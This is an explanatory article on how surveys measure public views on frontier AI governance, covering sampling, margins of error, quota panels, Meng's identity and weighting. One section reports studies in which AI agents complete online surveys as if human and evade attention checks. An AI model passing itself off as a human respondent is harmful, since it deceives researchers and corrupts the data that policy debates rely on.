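# Measuring what publics in different countries want from the governance of frontier AI

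## What surveys on frontier AI governance measure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these are the large models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build, and most people use them through chatbots. The governance of frontier AI covers the rules and institutions that control how companies train, test and release these models. Pollsters in dozens of countries now ask people what they want from that governance, and governments, companies and campaigners cite the answers.

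A survey on frontier AI governance typically reports the percentage of people in a country who gave a particular answer. What that percentage measures depends on who answered and how they understood the question.

### The choices put to the public

Most of the debate concerns a few proposals. Safety standards would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and address any they find. Licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model above some level of capability, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. A pause would stop the training of more capable models for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. An international agreement would bind several states to the same limits. All of these proposals raise the question of whether a national government, an international body or the companies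 themselves should regulate.

The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about some of these choices in a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited the respondents from its online panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, and ran the questionnaire in December 2025. The survey is a good running example because Lundgren and Tallberg publish their weights, attention checks and questions, so outsiders can inspect almost every step.

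Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Governments already differ along these lines. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the European Union's model as built on precaution and public authority, while the United States has stressed innovation and a leading role for the market, and China combines rapid development with central political control.

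### Estimates and margins of error

The target population of a survey is the group of people it is meant to describe, such as all adults living in India. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), a six-country study from a Dutch research programme, covers people aged 18 to 70, so its percentages exclude the views of anyone over 70.

A filter question can further shrink the population a survey describes. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup first asks people whether they have heard of AI and skips the attitude questions for those who have not. In Malawi only 12% had heard of it, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). With about 1,000 interviews in the country, figures on Malawian attitudes to AI come from roughly 120 people and describe about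 an eighth of adults.

A pollster needs a sampling frame, a list or procedure for contacting members of the population being surveyed. Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, recruits its US panel by post from a file of household addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to its *Methodology* (2025). For a survey like Lundgren and Tallberg's, the sampling frame is, in practice, Dynata's panels, so an Indian adult who never joined one could not take part.

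From the answers the pollster computes an estimate, the best guess at the figure for the whole target population. The margin of error states how far chance alone is likely to have moved that estimate. Another random draw from the same frame would bring in other people and give a slightly different percentage. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

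Here p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that about 95 out of 100 random samples would give an estimate within the margin of error of the figure for the whole sampling frame.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 members of its US panel. With p at 0.5, where the margin is widest, the formula gives 1.4 percentage points, but Pew reports 1.6. Some widening is normal because Pew interviewed extra Asian American adults and then weighted that group back to its true share, and unequal weights reduce precision.

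Pew's 1.6-point margin of error covers little besides random sampling error. Pew invited 5,854 panel members and 87% of them answered, but the cumulative response rate is 3% once Pew counts the people who had turned down the recruitment survey or left the panel before then. If the missing 97% differed from the people who answered by two points on a question about AI, the raw estimate would be off by about 1.9 points (0.97 times 2), more than the stated margin. Weighting might remove part of this error, but the published margin doesn't measure how much is left.

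The margin of error also doesn't depend on how a question is worded. If a slanted question led a tenth of respondents to agree, the pollster would still report a margin of about 1.6 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of interviews would halve that margin but leave the bias from the wording unchanged.

### Total survey error

Survey methodologists use the term total survey error for everything that separates an estimate from the true figure. They trace it through two series of steps, one from the population to the respondents and the other from an idea to a recorded answer, and error can enter at any step. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly divides the difficulties of opinion research into those of the sample and those of the survey's content.

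The chain that begins with the population has four links:

- **Coverage.** The frame leaves some people out. The error equals the share left out times the difference between them and everyone else, so a frame that misses 10% of adults whose views differ by 20 points shifts the result by two points.
- **Sampling.** Chance decides who gets an invitation. The margin of error belongs here.
- **Nonresponse.** Some of the people invited refuse or never reply.
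- **Adjustment.** Weights repair imbalances in traits the pollster has measured. Lundgren and Tallberg's weights use age, gender and education, and they can do nothing about a panel whose members are, say, unusually fond of technology for their age and schooling.

To measure support for AI regulation in general, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. This question leaves out much of what a researcher would need to know about how a public wants frontier AI to be governed. "AI" includes face recognition and spam filters as well as frontier models, and "regulation" could mean a labelling rule or a ban. Someone who wants chatbots labelled and someone who wants to halt the training of new models can both answer 7.

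Respondents then have to interpret the questions. In November and December 2025, Gallup tested draft questions in long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, asking how they understood each one. Lau and Nugroho report that participants mostly took AI to mean chatbots and often left out search tools or smart home devices. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup's final wording lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country.

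The products that come to mind are closer to frontier models than the word "AI" alone would suggest, which is fairly good news for anyone interested in frontier AI. But a person who pictures a writing aid may not be thinking of a system that could help someone break into a computer network. And 48 interviews can reveal a misunderstanding without showing how common it is.

The respondent then chooses an answer, and may do so carelessly or with a possible listener in mind. Finally, researchers code and store the answer. Lundgren and Tallberg ask how predictable AI's consequences are, on a scale from 1 ("very unpredictable") to 7 ("very predictable"). They subtract each answer from 8 so that high numbers mean unpredictable, and an analyst who forgot to do this would reverse the finding.

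Comparing countries makes measurement harder because survey errors usually differ in size from one country to another, so they don't cancel out. For example, the United Nations Development Programme ran most of its AI survey by telephone but used the web in Germany and the United States (*2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, 2025). A gap between Germans and the people interviewed by telephone could therefore come from their opinions, the way each group was reached, or both.

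### Two meanings of "calibrated"

An estimate is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches how far it tends to be from the truth. If a pollster publishes 100 estimates with 95% margins of error, the margins are calibrated if about 95 of them contain the true figure. If only 70 do, the pollster has been overconfident.

Election polls can be checked against the vote count, but nobody will ever count how many adults in Brazil want AI regulated. The accuracy of a survey on AI regulation can only be checked indirectly, by testing whether the same sample reproduces known census figures or whether two surveys that reached people by different routes agree. Since the usual margin of error covers only one of many sources of error, it is sensible to start by assuming that published margins are too narrow.

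An opinion is calibrated when how firmly a person states it matches how settled it is. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" holds a calibrated opinion if they would give much the same answer next month, or after hearing a decent argument for the other side. Their opinion is not calibrated if they first heard of the subject thirty seconds before answering.

How well a survey represents a population is separate from how firmly its respondents hold their views. A flawless random sample would accurately estimate how many people tick "strongly agree", even if most of them decided on the spot. A self-selected group of AI enthusiasts might hold very firm views without representing the country. Lundgren and Tallberg define preferences as comparative judgements that are stable enough to guide decisions but sensitive to context and information. Whether their respondents' choices meet this definition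 depends partly on whether those choices are stable over time. They list surveying people only once among the study's limitations.

### From one country to dozens

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early survey of the American public on AI and its governance in 2019. The international comparisons that followed at first dealt more with AI's effects than with rules for it. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) compared public opinion across countries on whether AI is good for society. The polling company Ipsos began its yearly AI Monitor in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, a team led by GovAI surveyed 13,350 people in ten European countries and the United States.

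Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They found the Global South starkly underrepresented and said there were too few good studies that track opinion over time.

Coverage has since widened a lot. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compared 25 countries and included a question about whom people trust to regulate AI. A year later, Pew interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries and ran two further surveys in the United States, as described in *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Pew asked only 13,696 of the 42,151, in 12 countries, about regulators, and reported their answers in *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) is the fifth wave of the Monitor. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more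 than 18,000 people by the British research firm Public First.

Gallup has the largest plans, which are to ask people in more than 140 countries about AI in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. The first results, from 37 countries, came out in September 2026. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that Gallup surveyed at least 1,000 people in each country.

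The table compares the main current surveys. Quota sampling recruits people until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and gender. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Survey | Countries | Sample size | Sampling method | Mode of interview | Sponsor or partner | Governance question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February to May 2026 | 12 of the 37 surveyed | 13,696 for this question | National samples, with designs that differ by country | Mix of telephone, face to face and online | Pew Research Center | Trust in one's own country, the US, China and the EU to regulate AI effectively |
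| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | 32 | – | – | – | Ipsos | None confirmed; covers excitement, nervousness and expected change |
| Gallup World Poll, first results, reported by Cave | 37, with more than 140 planned | At least 1,000 per country | – | – | Microsoft | None among its five areas: emotion, awareness, use, expected impact, trust |
| Public First, reported by GZERO Media | 15 | More than 18,000 | – | – | – | None confirmed; asked for top concerns over the next five years |
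| AlgoSoc, April 2025 | 6 | 6,961 | Quotas for age, gender, education and region | Online | AlgoSoc, with the research firm Glocalities | What AI regulation should protect; agreement with six statements on who should do what |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 7 | 14,239 | Quotas for age, gender and education, from Dynata's panels | Online | Universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm | Whether AI requires regulation; choices between safety and innovation, government and firms, national and international rules |

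Surveys that cover more countries are not necessarily more informative about governance. Gallup's programme covers by far the most countries but has no question on rules, while the two surveys in the table with the fewest countries have the most detailed questions about rules. None of the governance questions listed mentions frontier models specifically, and none includes licensing or a pause as an answer option.

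Pew's question measures trust in regulators, which is related to who people think should regulate AI but is not the same. A person may trust China to regulate AI competently and still not want to live under its rules. The question is also an unreliable measure of trends so far. Pew asked it in 25 countries in 2025 and in 12 different ones in 2026, so a shift in the typical answer could come entirely from the change of countries.

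## Quota samples and probability samples

Pollsters who survey the public about AI find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a sampling frame, so that everyone in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For a quota sample, they accept willing respondents until the sample matches the population on a few traits. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that each person's chance of selection is known, which is not true of a quota sample.

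### Drawing the sample

To draw a probability sample of American adults, a pollster might start with a file of household addresses. A computer picks addresses at random, the pollster writes to each one, and a second random step selects one adult in the household, so nobody can volunteer. The pollster keeps contacting people who don't reply, because if a willing neighbour replaced a reluctant household, the selection would no longer be random. If every adult had a 1 in 50,000 chance of selection, each respondent represents 50,000 adults.

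Many pollsters go through these steps once to build a panel and then draw from it for each new survey. Pew does this in the United States, and so does Ipsos with its KnowledgePanel. The members answer online, so an online survey can still use a probability sample.

A quota sample usually starts from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, mostly for a reward. Dynata, which supplied Lundgren and Tallberg with respondents, recruits its members through online channels and partner networks. The pollster uses official statistics on the population's make-up to set a target for each quota cell, such as women aged 18 to 34. The company then sends invitations, asks screening questions and closes each cell once enough people in it have answered.

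A survey company may fail to fill a quota. Lundgren and Tallberg had a quota for education, yet people with low education made up only 5.2% of their Indian sample, about 107 of 2,060 respondents. The share was 3.8% in South Africa and 3.0% in the United Kingdom. Giving these few respondents more weight doesn't replace the people missing from the sample.

### The assumption inside each quota cell

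A quota sample gives the right answer if, within each cell, the people who take part hold the same views on average as the people who don't. For example, the 25-year-old women on the panel have to think about AI much as other 25-year-old women do. This assumption is doubtful when an online panel is surveyed about technology, because everyone on the panel was comfortable enough online to join it.

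An invented example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that 40% of adults use AI tools and that users are less keen on a pause in AI development than non-users. The panel contains too many users:

| Group | Share of adults | Share of the panel | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| Non-users | 60% | 35% | 60% |

Among all adults, support is 0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 60% = 50%. On the panel it is 0.65 × 35% + 0.35 × 60%, or about 44%. The pollster can meet every age and gender quota and still report 44%, because users are over-represented in every age and gender group. With 2,000 respondents the stated margin of error would be about 2.2 points, so the published range would exclude the true figure of 50%.

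A quota for AI use would fix this sample, but the pollster would need to guess that AI use matters and to know, from a good survey of the whole population, that 40% of adults use AI. Some other trait, such as trust in technology companies, might then cause the same problem. Random selection avoids this because it brings in users and non-users in roughly their true proportions, whether or not the pollster has thought of the distinction.

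That advantage shrinks when people refuse, because the pollster can't control who replies. If AI users reply more often than non-users, the random sample overrepresents them, as the panel does. Pew's cumulative response rate is 3%, so this bias could be large.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whichever way the pollster found the respondents:

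error = ρ × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

The error is the sample's figure minus the population's. N is the size of the population and n is the number of respondents. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answer in the population, which measures how much people's answers differ. For a yes-or-no question, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. Its maximum is 0.5, when opinion splits evenly.

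The remaining term, ρ (rho), is the correlation, across all adults in the country, between taking part (1 if they do, 0 if they don't) and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If supporters of a pause are exactly as likely to take part as everyone else, ρ is zero and so is the error.

Suppose half of a country's 200 million adults support a pause, and a survey of 2,000 people has a correlation of 0.0003. The square root is about 316, so the error is 0.0003 × 316 × 0.5 = 0.047, and the survey would put support at 54.7%. On this question, the survey is about as accurate as a simple random sample of 111 people, which has a typical error of 0.5 / √111, or 4.7 percentage points.

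The correlation is only 0.0003 because hardly anyone in a country of 200 million takes part in any one survey, so taking part can't correlate strongly with anything. Yet the sample contains about 1,095 supporters and 905 others, which means supporters were 21% more likely to take part. A difference of that size in willingness to answer a survey about AI is easy to imagine.

Under a random draw with full response, the correlation would typically be about 1 / √N, here 0.00007. The hypothetical correlation is about four times that. Meng argues that when people select themselves, the correlation is extremely unlikely to stay near the level that random selection normally produces.

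The same formula applies to the panel with too many AI users. Its error of 6.25 points corresponds to a correlation of about −0.0004 in a country of 200 million, and the 2,000 interviews are about as accurate as a random sample of 64. Interviewing 20,000 people from the same panel would leave the estimate at 44% while cutting the stated margin of error to 0.7 points. A bigger biased sample makes researchers more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

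If the correlation stays at 0.0003 and the population grows from 200 million to 800 million, the error doubles to 9.5 points. But a panel survey in India need not be less accurate than the same survey in Britain, because the error depends on how much the participation rates of supporters and opponents differ. If supporters are 21% more likely than opponents to take part in both countries, the error is the same in both, and the correlation is smaller in India.

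Pollsters can't use the identity to correct their estimates, because they can't calculate the correlation ρ from the sample. The sample contains only people who took part, so pollsters can't compare them with people who didn't. They can calculate ρ only when an outside count, such as an election result, gives the true figure for the population.

### Surveys checked against vaccination records

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American authorities recorded how many adults had received a first vaccine dose, while several large surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the official records.

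| Survey | How people came to take part | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | Invitation to members of a panel recruited from random addresses | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random draw from households whose email address or phone number the Census Bureau had | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | Random draw from active Facebook users | About 250,000 per week | 17 points |

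The Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million responses a week, but in April 2021 it was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Even if the official records were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still have been at least 14 percentage points.

None of these was a quota sample. Both large surveys began with a random draw, and their errors came from who was on the list and who replied. The Census Bureau had contact details for about 81% of the households in its address file. It adjusted its results for age, sex, education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. So among people who matched on all four, those who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. Quota sampling assumes there is no such difference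 within its cells, and that assumption failed here even for one of the best-equipped statistical offices in the world.

The surveys' errors also distorted comparisons over time and between states. The errors of both large surveys grew from one wave to the next, so they didn't cancel out, and both surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Bradley and colleagues also compared each survey's ranking of the American states by vaccination rate with the official ranking. The match was poor in March 2021, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Facebook and 0.26 for the Census Bureau, where 1 means an identical order. By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74. Ranking countries by support for AI regulation is the same kind of comparison, with more differences between the samples.

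Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with vaccination records. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the 34 differed from the records by more than chance would explain.

Survey errors were larger still in India, which appears in many AI surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* covers India from May to September 2021. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, the international counterpart of the Facebook survey, had a median sample of 25,000 and overestimated the share of people with a first dose by 37 points on average. The polling firm CVoter interviewed about 2,700 people at a time and overestimated the share by 14 points.

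Vaccination is a behaviour and support for AI regulation is an opinion, so these errors can't be used to predict the size of errors in polls on AI regulation. The cause is probably similar, though. People who are online, educated and willing to fill in questionnaires were more likely to get vaccinated, and they probably also use AI more often.

### The "connected" samples in Ipsos's survey

For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 people online in 32 countries, about 1,000 in each of the larger markets and 500 in most others. Ipsos considers 17 of the national samples representative of adults under 75. The other 15 samples are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. They come from Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. Ipsos advises readers to treat the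 results from these countries as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.

The caveat applies to the Monitor's most quoted contrast, between enthusiastic emerging economies and nervous rich ones. In 13 countries, more than half of respondents said AI products make them excited, and all but South Korea are on the list of connected samples. Some of the enthusiasm may therefore come from sampling city dwellers with degrees and good internet connections, who might be just as enthusiastic in a poorer or richer country.

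Differences between the samples can't account for the whole pattern. South Korea reached 74% with a sample that Ipsos considers representative, while Chile, Ireland and Israel stayed below half with samples of more connected people. But where a sample covers only the connected segment, it's hard to say how large the real gap between countries is. In India, 79% were excited. If the connected segment made up 60% of Indian adults (an invented figure), the share of all adults who are excited could be anywhere from 47% to 87%, depending on the people Ipsos didn't reach. The precision Ipsos states for a sample of 1,000, plus or minus 3.5 points, doesn't include this much larger uncertainty.

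### Careless and fraudulent answers

Meng's identity assumes that every recorded answer is true, but some answers in opt-in panels are false. Panel members paid per survey earn more by finishing faster or by claiming to belong to whichever group the pollster needs. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by the researcher Litman, who found people on social networks trading tips on getting into paid surveys, as well as posts selling worker accounts for a crowdsourcing site. Many respondents whom researchers had taken for bots were people in other countries who knew little English. This kind of fraud is a problem for surveys that compare countries because it assigns people to the wrong country.

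In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew Research Center analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Depending on the source, 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents gave bogus answers, compared with 1% on panels recruited from random addresses. In a later Pew survey, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

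The bogus respondents in Pew's study tended to choose positive answers, so their answers didn't cancel out. If 6% of a sample agrees with everything and the rest splits evenly, the survey reports 53% agreement instead of 50%. The distortion is worse for rare views, including those behind headlines about a small but alarming minority. An opinion that 1% of people hold would appear to have about 7% support.

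Researchers try to catch careless respondents with attention checks, questions that have one correct answer for anyone who reads them. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people a list of eleven news sources under what looked like a question about their media habits. The text told them to ignore that question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 61% passed:

| Country | Passed the attention check |
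|---|---|
| South Africa | 71.5% |
| China | 69.0% |
| United Kingdom | 61.7% |
| Germany | 59.9% |
| Brazil | 58.5% |
| United States | 56.5% |
| India | 47.4% |

Someone who ticked boxes at random would almost never pass, so the 8,631 people who passed must have read the instruction. Failing is weaker evidence of inattention, because the check was demanding and a person who skims a question about news sources may still read one about AI carefully.

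Lundgren and Tallberg kept everyone in their main analysis, then repeated the experiment's analysis with only the people who had passed the attention checks. The results were substantively the same, with slightly more pronounced preferences. This is to be expected if inattentive people choose more or less at random between two proposals, since random choices pull every measured preference towards an even split.

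Random answers pull an average score towards the middle of the scale, and more so where more people are inattentive. On the 7-point question of whether AI requires regulation, India had the lowest average, 4.8. In the extreme case where every Indian who failed the attention check answered at random, averaging 4, those who passed would have averaged about 5.6, level with China. But South Africa is evidence against attributing low averages mainly to inattention, because South Africans passed the check most often and still had the second-lowest average, 5.1.

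An attention check also doesn't correct for who joined the panel. In Pew's study, 84% of the bogus respondents passed such a check.

### Answers from language models

A language model can also pass such checks. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, published a test of an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a human's and that it evaded detection. In an abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concluded that survey researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

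Researchers dispute how often this happens in paid panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent completing a survey it is given doesn't show that it could open a panel account, build up a believable history and answer survey after survey undetected. Panel companies check devices and track how members behave over time, and Westwood didn't test an agent against these checks. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check the central result.

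Measured rates of AI-generated survey responses vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of samples from 13 companies. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from the other. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions to the research group's own studies, including one that mentioned not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do".

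Part of the gap comes from the task. The high figures are for open-ended questions and other writing, where a chatbot saves a person a lot of effort. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* likewise puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. People answer most questions about AI governance by clicking on a scale, which takes less time than consulting a chatbot. But a fully automated respondent can click through a scale as easily as it can write.

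The reassuring figures also come from interested parties. Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, paid for the study of 13 companies and built the tool that detected the machine-written text. One of the five people who wrote the reply to Westwood works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, but its point about the missing field evidence is still a good one. For now it seems reasonable to treat machine-generated answers as a minor problem on well-run panels and a potentially serious one on bad panels. If machines write 1% of the answers, they can move an estimate of 50% by at most half a point, but if they write 16%, they could move it by up to eight points.

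### The case for quota samples

Quota samples remain popular because they are cheap and fast and reach countries where few pollsters have a randomly recruited panel ready. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed all seven of their countries within a month. Two political scientists could hardly have organised seven surveys of randomly drawn addresses in that time, and a slower survey risks being out of date when AI products change every few months.

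Defenders of quotas also point to low response rates in probability samples. *Understanding and Increasing Influenza Vaccination Acceptance*, an article based on a national US survey, notes that refusals have risen greatly since mobile phones replaced landlines, and that American researchers now mostly rely on large panels. For *The Relationship between US Adults' Misconceptions about COVID-19 Vaccines and Vaccination Preferences*, the research organisation NORC invited 4,526 members of its panel, but only 1,027 (22.7%) completed the survey. When so few people answer, a probability sample also depends on the assumption that those who answer resemble those who don't.

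This narrows the gap between the two methods but doesn't close it. A company that runs an opt-in panel usually can't tell who saw its advertisements and ignored them. A pollster who draws addresses at random knows which ones didn't reply, can write to them again and can compare their neighbourhoods with the rest. The Axios–Ipsos results suggest that such care helps even when many people refuse.

Quota samples are easiest to defend in experiments. Suppose a panel has too many AI users, and a researcher shows a random half of it an argument for a pause, then compares the two halves. Both halves have the same surplus of AI users, so the surplus can't create a difference between them. If the argument raises support by 10 points among users and non-users alike, the experiment will find an effect of about 10 points whatever the panel's share of AI users.

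The defence weakens if the argument works better on some people than on others. If it raises support by 4 points among users and 14 among non-users, the average effect is 10 points in a population with 40% users, but 7.5 points on the panel, where 65% are users. The direction of the estimated effect is still correct, but its size depends on who joined the panel.

When Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights from their experiment, which changed the balance of ages, genders and education levels, the estimates pointed the same way and were similar or slightly larger. This is some evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the balance of those three traits, but it can't rule out an effect from a trait that nobody measured.

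Their results may also depend more on the mix of respondents than the results of an experiment with a single argument would. The effect of putting "safety" in a proposal is an average across respondents who want different things. The preference for safety over innovation was stronger among people who see AI as a risk, and weaker among those who combine high education and income with managerial or professional jobs. If the panels contain too many well-off professionals, or too few people who worry about AI, the population's preference for safety is stronger than Lundgren and Tallberg measured. A small effect, such as Brazilians' slight preference for regulation by technology firms over government, could reverse with a different mix.

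## Weighting a sample to match a population

A weight is a number that makes a respondent count for more or less, so that the sample matches known population shares. If women are half of all adults but only 40% of a sample, the pollster can give each woman a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each man a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Estimated support for a pause in AI development is then the total weight of the respondents who support it divided by the total weight of the sample.

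For a probability sample, the pollster bases each person's starting weight on their chance of selection, so someone with half the usual chance gets double the weight. In a quota sample those chances are unknown, so everyone normally starts with a weight of 1, and all of the adjustment comes from matching the sample to population figures.

### Post-stratification and rim weighting

In post-stratification, the pollster sorts respondents into cells that combine several traits, such as women aged 18 to 34 with a degree. Everyone in a cell gets the same weight:

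weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

Weighting by cell, meaning each combination of traits, requires the population share of every cell, but official statistics often give only the total for each trait. Dividing the sample into cells also leaves few people in each. Four age bands, two genders and three education levels make 24 cells, and the 107 people with low education in Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample would be split among eight of them. Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell, because it can only adjust the influence of people already in the sample.

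Rim weighting, also called raking or iterative proportional fitting, needs only the total for each trait. The pollster adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals are close to their targets. Dynata used this method for Lundgren and Tallberg.

Suppose a survey has 100 respondents: 50 young people with high education, 10 young people with low education, 30 older people with high education and 10 older people with low education. In the population, half of adults are young and half have high education. The table shows the total weight in each cell after each step.

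| Step | Young, high | Young, low | Old, high | Old, low | All young | All high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Round 1, age | 41.7 | 8.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 79.2 |
| Round 1, education | 26.3 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 46.3 | 50 |
| Round 2, age | 28.4 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 27.9 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Round 2, education | 28.1 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 50 |

The pollster first multiplies the weights of young people by 50/60 and those of older people by 50/40. Age now matches the population, but people with high education still make up 79.2% of the total. The pollster then multiplies their weights by 50/79.2 and those of people with low education by 50/20.8. This corrects education but lowers the share of young people to 46.3%. The second round repeats both steps with much smaller corrections.

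The procedure stops when every total is within a chosen tolerance of its target. Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009), in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, give the example of 0.1 percentage points and say that most surveys need 3 to 10 rounds. Here the young share is 49.94% after two rounds, so the pollster can stop. Education matches its target exactly because the pollster adjusted it last, which is why Battaglia and colleagues recommend adjusting the most important trait last. They also suggest limiting the number of rounds, to 75 for example, because contradictory targets or nearly empty categories can keep the totals from converging.

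Dividing each cell's total by the number of people in it gives the final weights. They are 0.56 for young people with high education, 2.18 for young people with low education, 0.73 for older people with high education and 2.82 for older people with low education.

Rim weighting doesn't guarantee that combinations of traits match the population. Suppose schooling has expanded recently, so that 35% of adults are young with high education, 35% are older with low education, and the other two groups make up 15% each. Both traits still split 50–50. If 70% of older people with low education and 40% of everyone else support a pause, true support is 50.5%. The unweighted sample gives 43% and rim weighting gives 48.5%. Post-stratification would remove the remaining two-point error. The error would also disappear if the opinion gap between young and old were the same at both levels of education, because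 the totals for each trait would then be enough to determine the average.

### What unequal weights cost

When some people count for far more than others, the estimate depends heavily on a few answers and becomes less precise. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed an approximation that needs only the weights:

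design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of weights / mean weight)²

The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. It is the size of an equally weighted random sample that would have the same precision. The 100 invented respondents have weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.77, which gives a design effect of 1.59 and an effective sample size of about 63.

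Lundgren and Tallberg publish the standard deviation of the weights and the largest weight for each country, and the mean weight is always 1. The other figures in the table follow from Kish's formula, and the margin of error is for an answer that half of respondents give.

| Country | Respondents | Standard deviation of weights | Largest weight | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
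|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,010 | 0.16 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1,960 | 2.2 |
| China | 2,036 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 1,925 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2,012 | 0.23 | 1.89 | 1.05 | 1,911 | 2.2 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | 0.87 | 4.16 | 1.76 | 1,176 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 1.89 | 16.37 | 4.57 | 444 | 4.7 |
| India | 2,060 | 2.39 | 17.36 | 6.71 | 307 | 5.6 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 2.37 | 16.35 | 6.62 | 306 | 5.6 |

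Without the design effect, the margin would be 2.2 points in all seven countries. Precision falls most in the three countries where Dynata found the fewest people with low education. In India, the respondent with a weight of 17.36 makes up 0.8% of the total weight, so changing that one person's answer from yes to no would move the national percentage by 0.8 points.

If the 107 Indians with low education all had one weight and everyone else in the Indian sample shared another, the weights' standard deviation of 2.39 would imply a weight of about 11 for each of the 107. By this rough calculation, they would together account for about 58% of the Indian result.

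The weights may still be worth using. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rises with education. Holding other characteristics constant, people with high education scored 0.66 points above those with low education on a 7-point scale, and people with a middle level scored 0.50 above. If those gaps apply in India, raising the share of people with low education from 5% to 58% lowers the country's average by about 0.3 points. It also widens the margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.22 points. The correction is worth the wider margin if the 107 respondents resemble the many Indians with low education who never joined an online panel.

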